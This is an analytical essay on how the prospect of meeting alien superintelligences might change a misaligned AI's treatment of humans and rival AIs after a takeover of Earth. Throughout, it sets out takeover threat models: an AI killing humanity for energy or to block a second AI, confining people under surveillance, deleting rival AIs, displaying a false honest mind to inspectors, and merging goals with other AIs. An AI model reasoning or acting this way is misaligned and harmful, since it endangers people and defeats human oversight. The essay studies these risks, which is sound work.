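# How the prospect of meeting alien superintelligences would affect a misaligned AI's treatment of rivals on Earth

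## What does meeting aliens have to do with rivals on Earth?

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended. People who study AI risk often ask what a misaligned superintelligence would do once it controlled Earth, but they mostly ignore the rest of the universe. An AI with large ambitions would probably spread into space, and other civilizations may exist far away, some with superintelligences of their own (alien AIs).

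On Earth, the AI would face people and machines much weaker than itself. People who had built one superintelligence might still build a second, and the AI could prevent that by force. It could not count on doing the same to alien AIs, which might be as strong as it is or stronger. Expecting to meet them might change how the AI treats its weaker rivals on Earth.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a reason to think that the prospect of meeting aliens might affect how a misaligned AI treats rivals on Earth. In its analysis, an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around doesn't need to care how others treat it, and it keeps its goals as they are. An AI with a few powerful neighbors does need to care, and would probably rewrite part of its own goals, in a way the neighbors can observe, so that they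 believe its promises and threats. An AI among many close competitors, where falling slightly behind is fatal, would give up nearly everything it originally wanted and keep whatever helps it beat its peers. An AI that rules Earth is in the first situation only if it doesn't have to deal with comparably powerful aliens.

In one illustrative story, an AI that wants paperclips spreads to nearby galaxies and runs into coalitions of alien superintelligences. By the end, only a small percentage of its motivation concerns paperclips. The AI spares humanity because it changed its goals much earlier, while its programmers could still switch it off, and not because of the aliens. The story therefore shows how weakness can make an AI accommodating, but not whether expecting to be weak in the distant future would do the same to an AI that is strong today.

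### The case for elimination

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) sets out the standard argument that a misaligned AI would destroy humanity. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, assumes an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people and has some other goal that more matter and energy would serve.

People live on matter and energy that the AI could use. Soares recalls from memory that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he has not rechecked the figure. Extra energy early on lets the AI start expanding faster, so its probes can reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. Even an AI that left the biosphere alone could kill everyone in it by building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the sun, which would cause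 Earth to freeze.

Soares argues that Earth's small size would not protect it, because an AI could mine both Earth and the asteroids. An indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argues that an AI would not spare Earth just because the sacrifice was small, and illustrates this with money. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault does not send $77.18 to whoever asks for it.

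Usefulness would not protect people for long either. The number of horses fell sharply after the automobile arrived, and most of those left are kept because people like them. Soares argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

All of this assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to whether people survive. Soares says so, and he believes a real AI would be that indifferent, but he treats this as a separate claim and does not defend it in the post. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the post that this claim is the one that matters, because sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh them.

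*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, takes a position between the two. It accepts that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare anyone would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But it estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, so a slight motive could be enough. One motive it lists is compensation from aliens, so even creatures in distant galaxies might affect whether people on Earth survive.

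### The fear of a second AI

Besides fuel, Soares gives the AI another motive for killing people, which is to stop them from building a second superintelligence. Humanity alone may not threaten the AI, but another superintelligence could. Soares thinks that taking people apart is easier than protecting all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever they might build next.

Fear of rivals is harder to outweigh than indifference. Redwood Research estimates that a very small motive to keep people alive could save them from an AI's industrial growth. It would probably not save them if the AI found killing useful for taking or holding power. In that case, keeping people alive would have to be among the AI's main aims. Given a takeover, the estimates put the chance of human extinction from industrial growth at about 15 percent. Where growth does not cause extinction, the struggle for power adds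 a chance of about 5 percent. These figures, which are guesses from notes that their author calls low-effort, suggest that fear of rivals is the smaller danger to humanity as a whole. Still, an influence from aliens that is strong enough to counter indifference may be too weak to counter fear.

### Three parties and three policies

Rivals on Earth can be in very different positions. An existing rival AI can fight, hide, make offers and perhaps show the stronger AI how its mind works. A rival that humans might still build can do none of this, and for now it is only a risk that humans pose. Humans are also the stronger AI's makers, which may matter to aliens who have makers of their own.

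The AI has three main policies toward each party. It can eliminate the party by destroying it or whatever could produce it. It can confine the party, leaving it alive but powerless. Or it can bargain, granting the party a share of something by agreement.

| Party | Eliminate | Confine | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rival AI | Delete every copy | Run it on sealed machines, or store it switched off | Divide resources, or agree on a shared goal |
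| Rival that humans might still build | Destroy the people or the equipment needed to make it | Let people build only weak AIs that cannot spread | Deal with its would-be makers, since it cannot yet agree to anything |
| Humans | Kill everyone | Keep people alive under watch, without advanced computers | Give people territory or resources in return for something, such as a promise to build no rival |

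A misaligned AI could treat one rival well and another badly. Two AIs could make peace and then clear Earth of people together. Or one AI could delete every competing AI and leave the human population in place.

An ongoing contest between AIs may also be worse for people than a single AI's victory. Christiano considers it the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. An AI at war with a peer may need to grow fast or seize the resources people need to survive, and a lead of a few days could win it a much larger share of everything. Soares does not expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI can more easily gain an advantage big enough to end the contest quickly. If Christiano is right, anything that helps AIs on Earth settle their differences also helps people, provided the settlement does not come at people's expense.

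### Stopping a rival without killing anyone

To build a superintelligence, people need advanced chips, a lot of electricity, technical knowledge and enough privacy to finish the job. An AI could stop them by taking away any one of these, and let them live. Wanting to prevent a second AI therefore gives it a reason to control people, and killing them is only one way to do that.

Soares answers that surveillance would have to catch every attempt by clever people doing their best to evade it, and he asks why the AI would leave such opponents behind it. A commenter on his post thought this difficulty was overrated. Several superintelligent guards for each person would take little more resources than the person's own upkeep, and they would be copies of security systems that the AI's society was running everywhere else anyway. Christiano likewise thought that a moderately advanced civilization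 could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. An AI that has only just seized power may have few robots and patchy surveillance, and Christiano grants that such an AI might find it hard to be safe from people without killing them. Redwood Research notes that an AI may also need human allies for a while, which is a reason not to kill people at that stage. Once the AI has factories and guards, it has much less to fear from people. The most dangerous period for humanity therefore comes early, when any meeting with aliens is furthest off.

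Confinement is also easier for the AI to reverse than killing, and it leaves the AI able to kill the confined population later. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay on whether a superintelligence would keep its makers alive, argues that an AI that does not know who is out there, or what they care about, has some reason to put off irreversible acts. The essay also concedes that the result could be grim, with people held at bare subsistence while the AI expands without them.

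Confining a rival AI is different from confining humans. A rival nearly as clever as the misaligned AI may find a way out that no human would. But the misaligned AI can switch the rival off and store it as a file, and then, unlike a human prisoner, it doesn't need food and can't make plans.

### What the AI stands to gain or lose

Most of what an ambitious AI could win lies outside the solar system. Two things limit the reachable universe, the region that a civilization from Earth could occupy. Cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies away so fast that a probe sent today would never reach them, and alien civilizations that defend their borders would stop it from spreading further. Sparing people would probably set the AI back mainly by delaying when it starts to spread, which would put some galaxies at the far edge out of reach.

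Whether an AI fights a rival or makes a deal depends partly on how much it values additional resources. With linear returns, each additional galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the last, while with diminishing returns each is worth less. Suppose that fighting a rival AI offers a 60 percent chance of the whole reachable universe and a 40 percent chance of nothing, while a deal offers half for certain. If the whole universe is worth 1, an AI with linear returns values the fight at 0.6 and the deal at 0.5, so it fights. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, a simple form of diminishing returns, the fight is still worth 0.6 but the deal is worth about 0.71, so the AI takes the deal.

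An AI with linear returns could still have reason to spare humanity. If doing so uses up a billionth of the reachable universe, a one-in-a-million chance of gaining an extra thousandth from aliens in return would exactly make up for it. But the AI would not spare humanity out of generosity with leftover resources, because it always has a use for more. If it has two linear goals, it puts all its resources into whichever gains more from each unit. A faint liking for humans would therefore not lead it to give them anything unless their survival gave it more value than its main goal would gain from the few resources that takes.

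### Three ways of making the choice

Alien AIs may be billions of light-years away, and some may not exist yet. Whether they can influence what a misaligned AI on Earth chooses now depends partly on its decision theory, the rule it uses to rank its options.

Newcomb's problem is a standard test case. A highly reliable predictor sets out two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

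Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) defines it as choosing the act with the best range of outcomes while holding fixed everything outside the agent's control. The contents of the closed box are already fixed, so the causal player takes both boxes and is $1,000 better off than with the closed box alone, whatever is inside it.

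Evidential decision theory does not hold things fixed. The agent picks the act that is correlated with the best outcomes. People who take only the closed box nearly always find a million in it, so the evidential player takes only that box.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in more than one place. *Decisions are not about changing the world* takes an example from their paper, in which an agent and her psychological twin must each either cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Because the twin reasons in the same way, the agent is in effect choosing for both, so she cooperates.

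An evidential agent would also cooperate with her twin. The two theories disagree when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the player can see the million. An evidential player takes both boxes, because she already knows what they contain. A functional player still takes one, because the predictor filled the boxes by working out what her procedure would do. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, calls that irrational because taking both guarantees an extra $1,000, though it acknowledges that nearly all the one-boxers leave with a million and most of the two-boxers with $1,000.

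*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* applies the three decision theories to an AI deciding what to do with its makers. A causal AI spares them only if doing so leads to something it wants, such as better treatment when it meets aliens. An evidential AI might spare them because doing so would be a good sign about its future, or kill them if it thinks that ruthless AIs are the ones that survive. A functional AI considers what would happen if every AI that reasons as it does treated its makers the same way.

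### How aliens could change the choice

There are six main ways the prospect of meeting alien AIs could affect whether a misaligned AI eliminates, confines or bargains with its rivals. Each depends on different conditions.

- Bargaining at home could become cheaper, because the AI needs ways to make reliable deals with alien AIs anyway, such as inspecting each other's minds or a value handshake, in which two AIs adopt one merged goal. Those methods would have to work with a much weaker party, and a deal would still have to be worth more to the AI than elimination.
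- The AI might want a reputation for restraint. Aliens would have to be able to find out what happened on Earth, and to treat the AI better or worse because of it.
- The AI might keep to an agreement with aliens it has never contacted, each side acting on its model of how the other decides. The AI's choice would have to be tied to theirs in a way that its decision theory counts, and the aliens would have to want Earth's rivals spared.
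- There might be cosmic norms, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for rules of conduct among the most advanced civilizations and other powers. The AI would have to be able to work out what they require, have a reason to comply, and find that they protect the weak.
- Aliens might pay for humans or a defeated rival to survive. Some of them would have to care, and to offer the AI more than survival costs it.
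- Aliens might instead make elimination more urgent. For that, delay or division at home would have to cost the AI ground against alien competitors, or a spared rival would have to be capable of siding with them.

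## Would an AI from Earth expect to meet alien AIs, and when?

All six of these influences depend on the AI having some reason to expect aliens. Nobody has observed any, so estimates of how many there are rest on indirect evidence, mainly when humanity appeared and the emptiness of the sky. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses both to estimate how far away the nearest "grabby" civilizations are. These are civilizations that expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy, and leave no untouched regions there in which a civilization like ours could arise.

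An AI that took over Earth and spread through space would be a grabby civilization too. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), Tristan Cook notes that an AI could destroy the civilization that built it and still become a grabby civilization. He presumes that AIs would also run the other grabby civilizations.

### Hard steps and human earliness

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the evolution of humans from lifeless matter required one or two "hard steps", each so unlikely that on most planets it would not happen before the planet became uninhabitable. Most later researchers have proposed more steps. Common candidates are the origins of life, of complex cells like those of animals and plants, and of human intelligence.

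If a step takes *a* years on average and a planet stays habitable for a much shorter time *T*, the chance that the step happens in time is about *T/a*. For two steps that must happen in order, with average waits *a* and *b*, the chance is about *T*²/(2*ab*), and for *n* steps it is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. Cancer risk climbs steeply with age for the same reason, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

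On the few planets where all the hard steps occur, they tend to be evenly spaced, with one more interval left before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total and has about 1.1 billion left. If those 1.1 billion years are a typical interval, about four hard steps have happened here. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and using that as the typical interval gives about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

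Humanity therefore seems to have appeared oddly early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the sun, some of them two thousand times longer. If producing a civilization takes six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. So if planets around long-lived stars can host life, most civilizations should appear there, in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life would arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

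The grabby aliens model explains humanity's apparently early arrival with a deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space after that. Any civilization that sees an apparently empty universe must therefore have arisen before the deadline, and humanity's date is ordinary among those civilizations.

### Three numbers and an empty sky

In Hanson and colleagues' simulations, grabby civilizations start at random places, spread at the same speed and stop where they meet. Three numbers determine the pattern, one of which is the exponent in the power law, which comes from the hard steps in Earth's history.

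Another is how often grabby civilizations begin. Hanson and colleagues estimate this by assuming that humanity's date is typical of when they start. If they started much more often, the universe would have filled up before now, and if they started much less often, humanity would again be strangely early. The assumption doesn't require humanity ever to become grabby, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they felt able to jump, without jumping.

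The remaining number, the speed of expansion, is estimated from the fact that astronomers see no grabby civilizations. According to the model, such civilizations should occupy between a third and a half of the universe by now, and any region of theirs that people could see would usually look much bigger than the full Moon. Whether people can see one depends on how fast it spreads. Setting aside the expansion of the universe, if a civilization starts a billion light-years away and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, its frontier arrives nine billion years after its first light, which leaves plenty of time to see it. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the gap is only about 110 million years. A young civilization is unlikely to arise during so short a gap, and it cannot arise once the frontier has arrived. People should therefore expect to see no grabby civilizations if they are common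 and fast, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that they spread at more than half the speed of light.

Hanson concludes in *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens* that bigger telescopes would not help much, because people would see such a civilization as something huge or not see it at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point more darkly in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, where he says that by the time anyone noticed such a civilization, it would almost have arrived.

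With these three numbers, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. About one arises for every million galaxies, and each eventually controls 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Most galaxies are small, and the Milky Way has about as many stars as a thousand average ones. Descendants of humanity would meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Much earlier meetings are possible but unlikely. In a scenario with a power of six and expansion at half the speed of light, only 1 percent of meetings happen within 19 million years.

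An older model by S. Jay Olson, which doesn't use the hard-steps power law, gives similar distances. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, reports that in Olson's work the regions held by such civilizations are on the order of a billion light-years away.

### What if there were no hard steps?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) argues that there may have been no hard steps, and that people appeared late in Earth's history because the planet could not have supported them earlier. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that for only the last 9 percent of its history. Complex cells seem to have evolved only once, but this does not show that the step was very hard, because other lineages may have made the same advance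 and died out, or the first to make it may have crowded out the rest. The paper presents its account as a testable alternative and does not claim to have refuted Carter.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps model but allows for long delays after each step. For example, microbes released oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before it built up in the air. Such delays leave less of Earth's history for the steps themselves, and Watson finds that only two or three fit.

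With so few steps, the case for a deadline is weaker but doesn't disappear. Hanson and colleagues calculate that with two hard steps, and if planets can stay habitable for 20 billion years, humanity would still be among the earliest 8 to 12 percent of civilizations. If there were no hard steps, aliens might be more common, and it would be harder to explain why none has taken over this part of the universe.

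*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) calculates how rare alien expansions would have to be for much of the universe to remain unfilled. The model has no hard steps. From 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, every galaxy has the same small chance per year of starting an expansion that prevents observers like us from arising in the regions it reaches. If these expansions spread at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever started one. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

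The universe also goes from almost empty to almost full over a narrow range of rates at which expansions start. The filled fraction is 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is that rate and k depends on the expansions' speed and the time available. If some rate fills half the universe, a rate ten times higher fills 99.9 percent of it, and a rate ten times lower fills about 7 percent. Since the true rate is uncertain by many factors of ten, an AI on Earth might expect the universe to be either almost empty or almost full. But an almost full universe would have left its makers hardly anywhere to evolve, so what the AI should believe depends on how it reasons from their existence.

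### Reasoning from our own existence

There are two standard ways of doing this. The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses in which more observers like us exist. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random pick from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, and so favors hypotheses in which we are typical of that group.

In Kipping's model, the self-indication assumption favors a universe about 63 percent filled by expanding civilizations. A higher rate of expansions goes with more civilizations like ours up to that point, but beyond it their number falls because the expansions leave them too little room. The self-sampling assumption gives little reason to prefer any particular rate, because even in an almost full universe, observers like us would all live in the gaps.

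Cook built a more detailed model that includes hard steps, the lifetimes of planets and the chance that a civilization becomes grabby. Under the self-indication assumption, he is almost certain that many grabby civilizations lie within the region that humanity's descendants could affect. Under the self-sampling assumption, he is about 85 percent confident that none do. He also considers people who don't update on their own existence and instead ask in which possible world their decisions matter most. The table gives the resulting confidence that humanity is alone in the observable universe, for three sets of starting assumptions about how easily life arises. In the rows for utilitarians, the percentages are better read as how strongly to act as if humanity were alone.

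| Way of reasoning | Life arises easily | Middle case | Life arises rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Self-sampling, among observers in civilizations that have not become grabby | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Utilitarian who wants the most total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Utilitarian who wants the highest average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |

A misaligned AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across the whole universe resembles a utilitarian who cares about total welfare. If it uses functional decision theory, it treats its choice as settling what every AI in the same position does. There are more such AIs in worlds where civilizations are common, so it would tend to act as if aliens existed even if it thought that unlikely. Cook finds that expecting conflict can reverse this. If meetings between civilizations usually end in destructive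 wars, the AI has less to gain in crowded worlds, so it makes more sense to plan for an empty one.

In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022), Hanson disputes the self-sampling result. He argues that Cook's starting assumptions already favor few hard steps and short-lived planets. Cook's median upper limit on how long planets stay habitable is about 10 billion years, while Hanson gives the actual median lifetime of planets as 5,000 billion. These assumptions leave little need for a deadline to explain why humanity is early. Cook's own tests partly support this criticism. When he allows for much longer-lived planets, the self-sampling probability that humanity is alone falls to around 58 percent. If it were certain that planets around long-lived stars could support advanced life, both anthropic assumptions would point to grabby aliens.

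A superintelligence could probably find out whether such planets are habitable. But it could not tell by observation which of the two assumptions is right, so it may remain unsure whether it has neighbors until it sees one.

The date of a meeting would be just as uncertain. Cook describes two possible worlds that fit the evidence well under different ways of reasoning. In one, the observable universe contains about 7,000 grabby civilizations, and people on Earth could expect to see one in about 1.5 billion years. In the other, there are about 150, the wait is around 20 billion years, and a civilization from Earth gets about half the space it would have had with no neighbors. Cook finds the chance of contact within the next thousand years negligible, even under the self-indication assumption.

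### Could they be here already?

These estimates assume that people would notice if they were living inside a grabby civilization's territory. But a civilization could expand just as far and leave most of its territory looking natural. It might let life evolve there and interfere only when a young civilization was about to become a rival. Such a civilization could already be in the solar system.

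Alien civilizations might stay inconspicuous to hide from stronger civilizations or to learn from younger ones. Spreading thinly might also help them avoid conflicts among themselves. One objection is that a single faction that preferred to build on a grand scale would reveal them all. Kipping mentions a general form of this objection, that it is dubious to explain the empty sky by assuming every civilization makes the same choice. But they would not all have to, because one early civilization could hold a region a billion light-years across and suppress any faction or newcomer that became too conspicuous.

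*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also questions whether expansion has to be visible, focusing on expansion by AI-run industry. It argues that the evidence behind the grabby model constrains how densely advanced civilizations can be spread through space more than how conspicuous they are. Astronomers have searched infrared images for galaxies glowing with the waste heat of a civilization that uses most of the galaxy's starlight, and have found no clear case. This result is evidence against conspicuous civilizations but hardly affects the case for quiet ones.

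The self-indication assumption supports the existence of quiet expansionists, because they leave room for many more observers like us than grabby civilizations do. This support is weak, since the assumption favors almost any hypothesis that makes the universe more crowded. There is no direct evidence that quiet expansionists exist.

For a misaligned AI, though, even a small chance of quiet alien neighbors would be worrying. They would be far older and stronger than the AI, and close enough to act immediately. They might be waiting to stop its first attempt to spread beyond the solar system. The AI would then be in roughly the same position relative to them as a second AI on Earth is relative to it.

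### Peers at the border and newcomers at home

If the grabby model is roughly right, the AI's dealings with aliens will be very different from its dealings with a new rival on Earth. By the time it meets an alien AI, both will probably have had hundreds of millions of years to develop. If physics sets a ceiling on technology, both will have reached it long before, so a head start of ten million years won't give either one better technology. They could still differ in size, because in the simulations the civilizations that start earliest tend to end up with the most territory.

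An AI from Earth and a distant alien AI could not have stopped each other from arising. News of an alien AI a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach Earth, and by then the alien AI may control thousands of galaxies. But a rival on Earth starts out within reach, in a data center that the first AI may already be watching, and cutting off its power may be enough to stop it.

Two grabby civilizations would meet at a border, far from most of what each owns. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, a territory of a million galaxies has a radius of about 500 million light-years. A probe at the border that asked its home system for instructions would wait at least a billion years for a reply, so in practice it would have to follow a policy it carried with it or one worked out nearby. Cook expects that an AI's values, its decision theory and some of its commitments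 may become fixed early. An AI might therefore have to think about aliens long before it meets any, perhaps when it launches its first probes, which could be soon after it takes over Earth.

An AI could plan to accommodate equals at a distant border and still delete every weak competitor it finds on Earth, so its policy toward aliens need not match its policy toward rivals at home. The grabby model does not indicate which combination of policies to expect. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations fight or coexist peacefully once they meet. They also allow that a grabby civilization might let newcomers develop inside its territory, as long as the newcomers could tell they were inside it.

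### How patient is the AI?

How much a meeting in 500 million years matters to an AI today depends on whether the AI discounts the future, meaning that it values something less the later it comes. An AI that discounted by 1 percent a year would value a galaxy a thousand years from now at about one 23,000th of a galaxy today. Even a rate of one part in a million per year would make aliens irrelevant, because over 500 million years it would shrink a galaxy's value to a fraction of its value today with more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. Most of the value would survive only if the rate were about one part in a billion per year or lower.

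An AI that doesn't discount the future at all could care a great deal about a small chance of contact. Suppose it thinks it has a 10 percent chance of meeting aliens, and that some policy it adopts now would make its final territory 1 percent larger if it meets them. The expected gain from the policy is then a thousandth of that territory, or a thousand galaxies out of a million. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would take far less than that, so if sparing them were such a policy, the AI would expect to gain far more than it gave up.

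But patience also makes a rival on Earth more frightening. If sparing the rival added a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything to it, that would cancel the whole gain. Patience therefore doesn't by itself make an AI gentler toward its rivals. It makes the AI weigh a distant and uncertain benefit against an immediate danger, with the same enormous territory at stake in both. (Any delay to its expansion would also cost it something.)

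An impatient AI would ignore aliens in distant galaxies but still fear a rival on Earth, because the rival's threat is close in time. It would have reason to take aliens into account only if quiet expansionists were already nearby.

A misaligned AI could be patient or could discount the future. But Cook suggests that civilizations that discount the future may expand less so they can enjoy what they already have. If so, the AIs that meet at distant borders will mostly be patient.

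## Does needing to bargain with aliens make it cheaper to bargain at home?

An AI from Earth that meets an equally powerful alien superintelligence at a distant border may want a deal that both sides will keep. The methods it develops for making such deals might also make a deal with a rival on Earth easy enough to be worthwhile.

Two AIs that want a deal have to choose one of the many agreements that both would prefer to fighting, and make sure that neither side breaks it. Most proposals for bargaining machinery address how to keep agreements, but not how the AIs would choose one.

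### How one AI could trust another

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways AIs might make sure they can trust each other in a deal. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds to see whether either plans to cheat. If their minds are too tangled to read, they might redesign themselves to be readable. Or they could jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust to represent their interests. This would take a lot of trouble, but it would make possible deals that nobody would risk with a partner who might cheat.

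Inspection can fail because an AI could display an honest mind while running a different one out of sight. Two AIs could avoid this problem by building a new AI together. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post, points out that they would only need to check the new AI while building it, which he thinks would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The two originals would then hand over all their information and property to the new one.

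Dai compares the AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of this, but a bigger company has more trouble getting its staff to serve the owners' interests. A new AI with exactly the goals its makers agreed on would not have that trouble. Dai therefore suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

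Minds that can't merge could each rewrite their goals to match an agreed common goal. They might need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done it, and Dai notes that no such party remains once only two blocs are left. An AI from Earth and a lone alien AI at its border would be in that position.

### Programs that read each other

AIs could also stay separate and each promise to cooperate if it can verify that the other will. Game theorists study such promises using programs that can read each other's source code before acting. The programs usually play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same game that the agent and her psychological twin faced. Suppose each program gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

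*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that can sustain cooperation. One, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both sides submit it, each gets 3 points, and a side that switches to any other program gets at most 1. But an alien AI is unlikely to have the same code as one from Earth.

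DupocBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects, so no opponent can exploit it. Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. They can prove that if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, that is enough to prove that they do cooperate.

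Being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection is still a stable outcome. In many real meetings, each side would also know only part of how the other works. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable. It also led to more cooperation in simulated evolution, where the strategies that score highest become more common.

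Reading real code has proved difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which analysis of opponents' code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models do better, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on programs that acted partly at random.

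Later models would probably score higher. But a superintelligence's mind would be vastly larger than these programs, and its owner might have designed it to fool inspectors. An AI would want to be far more than 88 percent certain before handing over its galaxies.

### How two goals become one

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal version of a value handshake, in which the AIs read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it can expect, and adopt a shared goal that reflects those terms. *Values handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI from Earth that wants paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they replace themselves with a single AI that wants a 60-40 mix of paperclips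 and thumbtacks.

Suppose the two AIs are contesting 100 galaxies. Fifty could each produce 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, and the other fifty could each produce 2 units of thumbtacks or 1 of paperclips. A war would destroy a tenth of everything, leaving the winner able to make 135 units of its product. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 81 units from fighting, and the thumbtack AI can expect 54.

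The merged AI could try to maximize 0.6*p* + 0.4*t*, where *p* is the number of units of paperclips and *t* the number of units of thumbtacks. In a galaxy that suits paperclips, making paperclips is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and making thumbtacks is worth 0.4. In a galaxy that suits thumbtacks, making thumbtacks is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and making paperclips is worth 0.6. The merged AI therefore makes paperclips in the first kind of galaxy and thumbtacks in the second.

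| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 81 | 54 |
| Each kind of galaxy divided 60-40 | 90 | 60 |
| One AI with the merged goal | 100 | 100 |

The AIs could reach the same result by dividing the galaxies and then swapping some, but a merged AI would have no swaps to negotiate. It would also respond as a single agent to anyone who attacked it.

A goal's weight can differ from the share of resources it receives, though. If the paperclip AI had a 70 percent chance of winning and the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, even a galaxy that suits thumbtacks would be worth 0.7 when making paperclips and only 0.6 when making thumbtacks. The merged AI would make no thumbtacks, so the thumbtack AI would rather fight than merge. One solution is to maximize the product *p*^0.7 × *t*^0.3 instead of a weighted sum. The merged AI would then always make some of both goods, because making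 none of either would reduce the product to zero. In this example, it would make 105 units of paperclips and 90 of thumbtacks, while dividing the galaxies 70-30 would yield 105 and 45.

The weights also depend on how much harm each side could do. If the paperclip AI could destroy half of the galaxies before losing a war, the thumbtack AI would have reason to accept a lower weight for its own goal. It is hard to say where fair bargaining ends and extortion begins, even if the AIs can read each other's minds.

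AIs that grew out of neural networks may not have neat formulas for their goals that they could average. They could still negotiate over a successor's goals, but would find it harder to work out what each was giving up. Today's AIs cannot merge like this. If the ability develops gradually, an AI that has just taken over Earth may not have it yet.

### Paying for the machinery once

An AI that expects to meet equals has to learn how to read unfamiliar minds, make its own mind readable and build a successor that both sides trust. Most of that work is the same whether the AI uses the results once or a thousand times. If it is going to do the work anyway because of aliens, only the extra effort of using the results on Earth should count against a deal with a rival there, and inspecting one rival in a data center might take very little.

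A rival on Earth would also give the AI practice for dealing with aliens. The rival has goals the AI didn't choose, and it may try tricks the AI hasn't thought of. The AI might easily correct a mistake in dealing with a much weaker rival, but could lose thousands of galaxies by making the same mistake with an alien AI.

The practice isn't worth much, however. The AI could build its own bargaining partners with all kinds of goals, or experiment on stored copies of the rival, without conceding anything. Bargaining with a rival it could delete at any moment would also teach it little about bargaining with an equal that could walk away.

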